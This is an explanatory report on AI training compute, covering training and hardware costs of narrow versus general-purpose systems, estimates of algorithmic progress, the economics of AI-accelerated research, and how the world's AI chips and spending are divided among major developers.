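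The costs were estimated by different methods, so they are less comparable than the FLOP counts. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives the costs for AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 but warns that both are rough outside estimates. The GPT-4 cost comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which adds the cost of energy to the value the chips lost during the training run. It finds that estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average.

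The remaining costs are converted from computing use. The AlphaFold 2 figure scales down Rahman and colleagues' estimate that 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 2023 prices. xTrimoPGLM-100B ran on 768 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for just over five months, or about 3 million chip-hours, priced here at one to two dollars each. The Grok 4 figure is based on a price of one dollar per H100-hour and is consistent with Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which says the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

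Some narrow systems take a lot of computation to train. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, took at least a third as much as GPT-3. Movie Gen, a video generator, came within about a factor of two of GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks two other video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though it labels those estimates speculative.

AlphaFold 2 also took less compute to train than many systems in its own field. Epoch AI finds that the largest specialised protein models use about a tenth as much training compute as the largest protein language models. If xTrimoPGLM-100B is typical of those language models, the largest specialised models take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, 20 times as much as AlphaFold 2. By February 2026 the largest biology runs had reached about 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of the largest general-purpose runs. Epoch AI thinks biology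 models are limited more by the supply and quality of data than by compute. They therefore use less compute partly because there is little suitable data to train on.

Using Grok 4 as the baseline exaggerates the compute advantage of narrow systems. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite having more pretraining data than any earlier model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. With a general-purpose run of 10²⁶ FLOP as the baseline, every ratio in the table would be a fifth as large, and AlphaFold 2's would be about 33,000.

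The two empty rows matter because driving systems and recommenders are among the most widely used narrow systems. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, large transformers such as GEM now power many recommenders, which are probably very profitable and use a lot of compute. Without a published figure for GEM, nobody outside Meta can say whether its training was closer in scale to AlphaFold 2's or GPT-4's.

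### Data, people and machines

A developer needs a whole cluster before training can start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times their estimate for the training run. They assume that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as better ones appear, so a run of a few months uses up only a small part of the purchase price.

By their estimates of Google's costs for chips, servers and networking, AlphaFold 2's 64 chips cost about $700,000. The hardware for GPT-4 therefore cost more than a thousand times as much. This difference helps explain why universities produce most of the published AI models in biology, while companies developed 71 of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues list as trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

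The final training run is also only part of the work. Cottier and colleagues assume that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments bring the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They estimate that hardware for the whole GPT-4 project cost $90 million. They also estimate that researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing GPT-4 and three other large models, and energy for only 2 to 6 percent.

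Their estimates leave out the cost of acquiring data, which for AlphaFold was far greater than the cost of computation. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 213,000 structures by early 2024. Biologists determined each structure in the laboratory, often by firing X-rays at protein crystals. RCSB, the archive's US operator, estimates that redoing an average structure would cost about $100,000. At that price, redoing the whole archive would cost about $21 billion, roughly two million times the cost of AlphaFold 2's final run.

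Public funders had paid for that work over decades, so DeepMind didn't have to. Someone building a narrow system for a field without such an archive would have to create the data first. General-purpose models also learned from work that others had paid for, including most of the public web, so neither kind of developer pays the full cost of its data.

For driving, the missing costs include the vehicles that collect the data. Tesla's customers buy the cars that collect its data, while a company that runs its own robotaxis has to buy the vehicles itself. The training figures also exclude inference. A program can predict a protein's shape once and save the result for everyone to use, but a recommender has to run again each time someone opens an app.

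### Teaching each skill separately

The usual reply to Drexler and Aguirre is that a general-purpose model learns many skills in one training run, while developers have to build a separate narrow system for each skill. Drexler acknowledges that critics expect his approach to have high development costs.

A rough calculation shows where those costs would fall. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists about 19,000 work tasks. Many overlap and many are physical, but the number gives a sense of scale. Building a specialist for each task would take:

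- at AlphaFold 2's scale, 19,000 × 3 × 10²¹ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a ninth of Grok 4's run
- at AlphaGo Zero's scale, 19,000 × 10²³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP or more, at least four times Grok 4's run

The specialists could therefore need more or less computation in total than a general system. Staff would cost much more than the computation. If each specialist took ten people a year to build, staff for 19,000 specialists would cost $63 billion, at the median pay of $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues assume for AI developers. That is about 180 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, and it excludes the cost of data.

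Drexler answers that AI would do much of this development. That could greatly cut staff costs, but the AI would need broad research ability, and the total would have to include its training cost. He also expects developers to reuse components. If 19,000 tasks need only a few hundred different ones, the total cost falls accordingly.

Biologists already save effort by building on shared models. Of the 1,196 biology models that Epoch AI collected for its February 2026 report, 253 started from an existing model, which their developers then trained further on a smaller set of data. The most popular starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein language models, with 58 models built on it. ESM-2 is narrow compared with GPT-4 but general within its field. Its success supports both sides, because one broad training run lowered the cost of dozens of specialist models without having to cover all human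 knowledge.

Aguirre suggests a similar compromise, in which a developer uses half the compute for general training and half for a narrower range of tasks. Halving a language model's training compute raises its avoidable error by only about 11 percent, according to the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Using the other half for the narrower tasks could greatly improve performance on them, provided there is enough data.

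Some jobs that look narrow need broad knowledge. Aguirre says a relatively small system can drive fairly reliably, but driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, and no list of traffic rules includes every such case. Drexler notes that translation improves when the system has knowledge of the text's subject, and concludes that a service can have a narrow task and still draw on wide knowledge. This is a sensible way to build a safe translator, but it loses much of the saving in training because the system still has to acquire the wide knowledge.

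### Where the two approaches compete

Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's specialised robot models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

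The specialist's 35-point lead is not a reliable measure of how much better it is, because the robot at Mercedes-Benz did one kind of work in a real factory, while Astra had ten tasks in a simulation. The simulation may have made Astra's work easier by leaving out some of the difficulties of real objects, but the variety of tasks may have made it harder.

The two percentages may also measure different things. If a task has twelve steps and a robot gets each one right 96 percent of the time, it will complete the whole task about 61 percent of the time. The same robot could therefore get either score, depending on whether the testers score single steps or whole tasks. With only 100 episodes, sampling error alone means Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 71 percent.

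DeepMind's specialist may not be a purely narrow system either. In 2025, Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics models by further training Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, on robot actions. If Gemini Robotics 2.5 was built in a similar way, part of its ability came from general-purpose training, and a fair estimate of its cost would include a share of the cost of that training. A useful comparison would run both systems in the same robot on the same production line and record the cost per packed part and how often a person had to step in.

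Mathematics is a clearer case of a general model displacing specialists. In 2024 DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later DeepMind entered a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, which solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit and reached the gold-medal standard. This version needed no separate system for geometry, though DeepMind had given it extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to study.

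Large language models do not appear to have made specialised tools unnecessary in biology. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using a large language model, slightly less than the share that acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The two may serve different purposes, since a biologist can use a chatbot to edit a paper and AlphaFold to predict a protein structure. Authors may also leave out some uses of either.

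Biologists can also combine the two by having a general-purpose model plan the work and run AlphaFold when it needs a protein's shape. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, with a general model as the coordinator. Aguirre, too, thinks existing general models are reasonably capable of understanding a request and working out what it would take. For a company that already has a model like Grok 4, training another specialist on the scale of AlphaFold 2 would add less than a thousandth of one percent to the computation. A laboratory that needs only protein shapes can use the specialist alone, without paying for the general model.

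## How much better software has lowered the demand

Any estimate of the compute needed to train AGI assumes a particular year's methods. Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, for example, assumes the methods of 2020, and better methods lower it. To measure this algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it each year. When the requirement halves, a developer with the same chips has twice as much "effective compute". Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in physical compute, so a small error in the yearly rate compounds into a large one within a few years.

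### Measuring the gain

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used as their benchmark the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks from public code until each matched that score, and counted the FLOP this took. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half the computation.

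The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small decisions. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the figure to 30. Hernandez and Brown still thought 44 was probably too low, because they measured how much less compute was needed to match AlexNet after 2012, but not how much more the methods before AlexNet would have needed. In machine translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a later statistical study of about a hundred vision models, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months.

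*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used statistics instead of retraining. It fitted a scaling law like Hoffmann's to the sizes, training data and test losses of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, but let each parameter and each training token count for more every year. The compute required for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

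From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scale still contributed more. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their model also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill, now at METR, that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

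### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most were worth less than a factor of two. They also tested LSTMs, older networks that process text one token after another. All the changes since the LSTM were together worth a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains are multiplied.

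They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, from about eightfold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical large run of 2023:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery that developers had been training overly large models on too little text, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, so a large company has gained far more from a decade of research than a student with one graphics card.

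This reconstruction is uncertain too. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation spans a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may partly explain why their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's.

They found that the rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute and invent nothing new. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Forecasters usually treat software and chips as separate sources of growth. If some of the software gain appears only because training runs keep getting larger, a shortage of chips or power would slow both.

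### Better data and cheaper copies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have raised training efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes much of the remaining gain to better data. He checks this against nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019.

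Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from tuning the program to its chips and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but if he is right about the hardware, software made training 100 times cheaper in seven years, or 1.9 times cheaper each year.

Developers also save compute by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Whoever builds the first AGI will have no stronger model to copy, so distillation will mostly reduce the compute needed for the second one.

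The distinction matters for the highest recent estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The analysis fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less compute than any model before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objects that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produce most of this result, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is a fair objection to using the estimate to measure how fast the best methods improve, but the estimate is still useful for judging how soon others can match a leading model.

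| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018 | 1.3-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models to 2023, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI | Image classifiers, statistical estimate | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training of recent models, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
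| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

### What the brain-based forecasts missed

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and lengthened it to between two and three years, or about a 1.3-fold improvement a year. She reasoned that researchers make the fastest progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, and that they couldn't directly improve the training of a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She had spent less time on this estimate than on her other three main inputs.

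In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's version of the model, using Epoch AI's data on what had happened since the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten applies his figures to both forecasters:

| | Expected per year | Actual per year | Expected over five years | Actual over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 160-fold | 600-fold |
| Software | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 3.7-fold | 240-fold |
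| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 600-fold | 140,000-fold |

The 2.8 is the expected 3.6 divided by 1.3. Physical compute grew faster than that partly because developers trained their largest models for longer, a factor not included in the forecasts.

After five years, effective compute was about 230 times the forecast. That much growth would have taken more than nine years at the expected rate. Software accounts for a factor of 65 and physical compute for a factor of less than 4.

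Astral Codex Ten attributes the software error to the choice of AlexNet, because progress looks slower on an easy task than at the frontier of AI. That choice explains most of the error, but Cotra also made it worse by cautiously adjusting Hernandez and Brown's rate, which reduced the expected five-year gain from 13-fold to 3.7-fold.

Ten years of threefold annual gains in software efficiency would lower Cotra's medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, two and a half times the largest training run that Epoch AI considers likely to be feasible by then. With gains of 1.3-fold a year, the requirement would still be 2 × 10³³ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of that run. Cotra's model might not allow the whole gain, however, because it caps how far software can lower the requirement, and the cap differs for each anchor.

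### One wrong input, or luck?

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with the corrected growth rates, which matches what many people in the field now expect. The retrospective leaves open whether the method basically worked or the match was luck.

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, and progress stayed smooth enough for effective compute to remain a useful measure. Changing one badly chosen number removes most of the error in their growth forecast.

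The 2030 date is weaker support because it agrees with current opinion rather than with an event, and people form that opinion partly from the same trends. Updating the growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox got to about 2030 by also assuming that the AI of 2024 could already do around 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. That assumption, which he admitted was hard to ground in data, lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

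So at least two inputs had to change. The second is the requirement, which nobody can check until someone builds AGI. The corrected software rate is also far from settled. Over five years, Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold a year gives a 41-fold gain, while Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year gives a 100,000-fold gain.

Cotra's model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research had warned about this, because Cotra used single values instead of ranges for the software rate and the price trend. A wide range for software alone would have put much more weight on early dates.

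### Whether better software needs more chips

If researchers can keep finding better methods without more chips, the demand for hardware will keep falling even when hardware runs short. AI that does research could then speed up its own improvement. But testing new methods takes compute. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

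The mistake that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected, for example, wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of expensive runs. Epoch AI cites a similar observation by Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

Better data, however, may not need larger runs. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which changes like the switch from LSTMs to transformers can't easily explain. Developers might also find methods that work well at any scale. Ho doubts that finding them is easy, since people have been searching for years, and gives about a 15 percent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI automates the research.

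Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so efficiency can triple again at the same pace only if effort triples too. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. Those 7 points must therefore triple research effort, so each point must add about 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a 7-point gain less than doubles research effort, so the feedback from better AI to faster research fades.

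That conclusion depends heavily on the threefold rate. If software improves tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the feedback is already strong enough. But the threshold rises again if much of the measured progress comes from larger training runs, because research effort then accounts for less of it.

AI is doing more of the coding. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which found that contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. But more code doesn't remove the need for experiments. According to another report on the list, millions of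 automated researchers could also get in each other's way, because someone has to divide up the work and combine the results.

There is little direct evidence on how far research labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. This shows that the experiments were worth running, but extra researchers might have managed with fewer. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had looked for evidence in how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. If the two are good substitutes, a company should use more of one when the other becomes relatively expensive. Their results were inconclusive.

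A company could test this directly by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gave almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a limit.

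## How computing power and money are divided between general and narrow work

Nobody publishes a figure for how much of the world's AI computing goes to general-purpose models and how much to narrow systems. Companies organise their accounts by line of business, and one line can include both kinds of work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports how much of its AI computing goes to its cloud division, but it doesn't separate the customers running chatbots from those running fraud detectors. The same chip can also do both kinds of work on the same day.

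Chip ownership is only a limited guide to how computing power is divided between general and narrow work. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies rent chips to customers, supply their own AI laboratories and use chips to improve products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI finds it unclear which of these uses is the largest. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Other owners include smaller cloud companies and national laboratories, which also use their chips for traditional scientific computing.

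### How much the largest developers use

The compute available to the companies that train the largest general-purpose models is a better starting point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
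| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but a chip can take months to start running in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one and two quarters, which leave about 16 million and 12 million H100e in operation. Dividing 6.1 million by these totals gives the five developers between 38 and 51 percent of the world's operating AI compute.

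The top of that range is slightly too high. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's and Meta's compute from the chips their parent companies bought, so a longer delay reduces those two estimates as well as the world total. With a two-quarter delay throughout, the five developers have about 5.6 million of 12 million, or 47 percent. This agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably had less than half.

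Errors in the individual estimates matter more. If all five developers were at the bottom of their ranges, they would have 27 percent of a world total of 16 million, and if all were at the top, they would have 73 percent of a world total of 12 million. The errors are unlikely to be that large and all in the same direction. If they are independent, the five developers together probably have between 5.2 and 7.5 million, or about 33 to 62 percent of the world's compute.

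OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices, which gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the main estimate.

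The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate may be biased, and this one fits poorly with Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, which was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using chips designed by Amazon and Google. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e at other sites to the 554,000 at the company's two large data centres near Memphis.

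### How Meta and Google divide their chips

Meta's AI laboratory shares the company's chips with its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and was running 74 percent of them, or 1.72 million. It attributes 52 percent of the running chips, about 0.89 million H100e, to the laboratory and the remaining 0.83 million to recommenders and other core products. It also attributes to the laboratory 0.09 million H100e that Meta rented from cloud companies.

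The evidence for an even split is weak. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders. But some capital spending is not for AI. Suppose 70 percent of the total went to AI and 51 percent to the core business. If the core business received all of the 30 percent not spent on AI, only 21 percent of the total would be left for its recommenders, less than a third of the spending on AI.

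Other evidence suggests a share closer to half. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's graphics chips. SemiAnalysis attributes roughly half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to the AI laboratory. Epoch AI puts the laboratory's share between 33 and 81 percent and calls its estimate "vibe-sy".

Meta has strong reasons to use its chips for both recommendation systems and general-purpose models. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, and the company credits AI recommendations for much of its growth in 2025. That same year, Meta promised its AI researchers more computing power per person than any competitor offered. The split may therefore have moved towards general-purpose models since the end of 2025.

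Google's case is more complicated because it also rents chips to other companies. Its chief financial officer said that about half of its computing for machine learning went to the cloud division in 2025, though it is unclear whether this means half the electricity, the money or the calculations. The cloud division also runs DeepMind's Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately. Applying its central percentages to the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running gives this division:

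| Use of Google's chips | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for business customers | 0.60 | 18% |
| Other cloud customers | 1.11 | 32% |
| DeepMind's research, and Gemini in consumer products | 0.97 | 29% |
| Advertising, search, maps and other internal uses | 0.74 | 21% |

Epoch AI thinks Gemini used less than a million H100e for business customers, because Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses and had less than a million for all its inference. For Google's internal half, Epoch AI looks at a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on that line in 2025, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also gets more computing for its money, since it designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

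SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training took about 40 percent of Google's compute. If half went to the cloud division, only 10 percent would remain for advertising, search and every consumer use of Gemini. That seems too little, because Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and the company also needs AI for translation, maps and self-driving cars. If so, either the estimate is too high or the two companies are measuring different things.

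### What the rest of the world's compute does

With 16 million H100e in operation, these estimates leave more than half of the world's compute unexplained:

| Use | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The five developers | 6.1 | 38% |
| Recommenders and other core products at Meta | 0.8 | 5% |
| Advertising, search and other internal uses at Google | 0.7 | 5% |
| Everything else | 8.3 | 52% |

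Not all of the computing power in the last row, "everything else", goes to narrow work. Some of it runs language models from smaller developers or open models that anyone can download. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, whose size Epoch AI doesn't know. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers too, and this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet, or about 0.4 million H100e. The last row also includes the leading Chinese laboratories, because Epoch AI began with American developers, the industry it knows best.

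Narrow systems also appear there, including models for biology, robotics and speech. The five developers don't use all their compute for general-purpose models. DeepMind, for example, also works on proteins. Epoch AI has no firm rule for whether a video generator counts as frontier AI.

General-purpose models probably still used more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If nearly all of the five developers' 6.1 million H100e went to such models, they would need another 1.9 million to reach 8 million, half of the total. That is less than a quarter of the unexplained 8.3 million, and Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may supply a fifth of the 1.9 million. The narrow share could be as low as about 10 percent, if only the identified uses at Meta and Google are narrow, or as high as about 60 percent, if all the unexplained compute is narrow too.

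### What the money pays for

The largest sums go into building data centres. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The hyperscalers account for most of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, including some for leases and power contracts for future capacity. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before.

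The five developers' part of the $1 trillion can't be reliably estimated from their share of compute, which would put it at $380 billion to $510 billion. The share describes chips already running at the end of 2025, while the money buys equipment for 2026 and later. Prices also differ. SemiAnalysis estimates that a recent Google chip costs 44 percent less to own and run per hour than an Nvidia chip of similar speed, so a dollar spent on one company's chips may buy almost twice the compute of a dollar spent on another's.

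OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Adding this rent to the $1 trillion would count some of the same chips twice, because cloud companies buy the chips and recover the cost from OpenAI's rent.

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 gives the most detailed public accounts of an AI developer. It shows $8.945 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, compared with $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports. Revenue grew much faster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic's spending on compute for each dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 to 48 cents in little over a year.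 Later figures from Sacra, a research site for investors, show a partial reversal:

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.51 |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.58 |

Anthropic attributed the latest rise mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Its compute spending covers more than serving customers, so the last column doesn't measure the profit on each answer.

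The company has promised to spend far more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion. Of this, $417 billion is for agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. The rest is for capacity that becomes available between 2028 and 2031. Parekh adds up the commitments to each partner and gets about $800 billion. Even the lower total is almost 14 times Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing quickly.

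### Products and research aimed at AGI

Some spending on general-purpose models pays for running products, such as a chatbot that rewrites emails, rather than for developing AGI. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between running products and R&D, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Anthropic leaned further towards research. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40.

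If all five developers had used half their compute for research and development, that half would have been about 3 million H100e, or 19 to 26 percent of the world's total. The amount aimed at AGI must be smaller, because much of this research makes current products cheaper or more reliable. But the two aims are hard to separate. For example, OpenAI can sell a better coding agent and also use it to help its researchers build the next model.

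OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion research and development budget for 2025 on compute and the rest on staff, data and other costs. A comparison based only on chips therefore understates what developers spend on research.

Before these companies became so large, researchers tried to measure work on AGI by counting projects. Seth Baum's 2017 survey found 45 in 30 countries, and a 2020 follow-up by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 in 37 countries. The surveys show who was trying to build AGI and why, but a project count is a poor measure of resources because a small academic group counts as much as DeepMind. The three largest projects in the 2017 survey were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience programme. DeepMind and OpenAI now have the most compute of the five developers.

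New laboratories with other designs have raised sums that are large for research but small compared with the leading developers' spending. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, raised a similar amount to build systems that learn from experience instead of human text. By comparison, Anthropic spent $1 billion on compute every nine or ten days in the third quarter of 2026.

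This imbalance doesn't show that investors have judged the new designs to be worse, because Anthropic can pay for most of its compute from sales, while a laboratory without a product has to raise all of its money from investors. $1 billion is plenty if Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm needs very little compute, but it would pay for only a few attempts if promising ideas have to be tested in very large training runs.

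### How the shares are changing

The five developers' share of the world's AI computing power rose by about two-fifths in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100e, so the developers' compute grew roughly 4.2-fold in a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. The size of the rise in share is uncertain because the 2024 estimates for DeepMind and Meta are mostly guesswork. OpenAI's growth, from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100e, is better documented.

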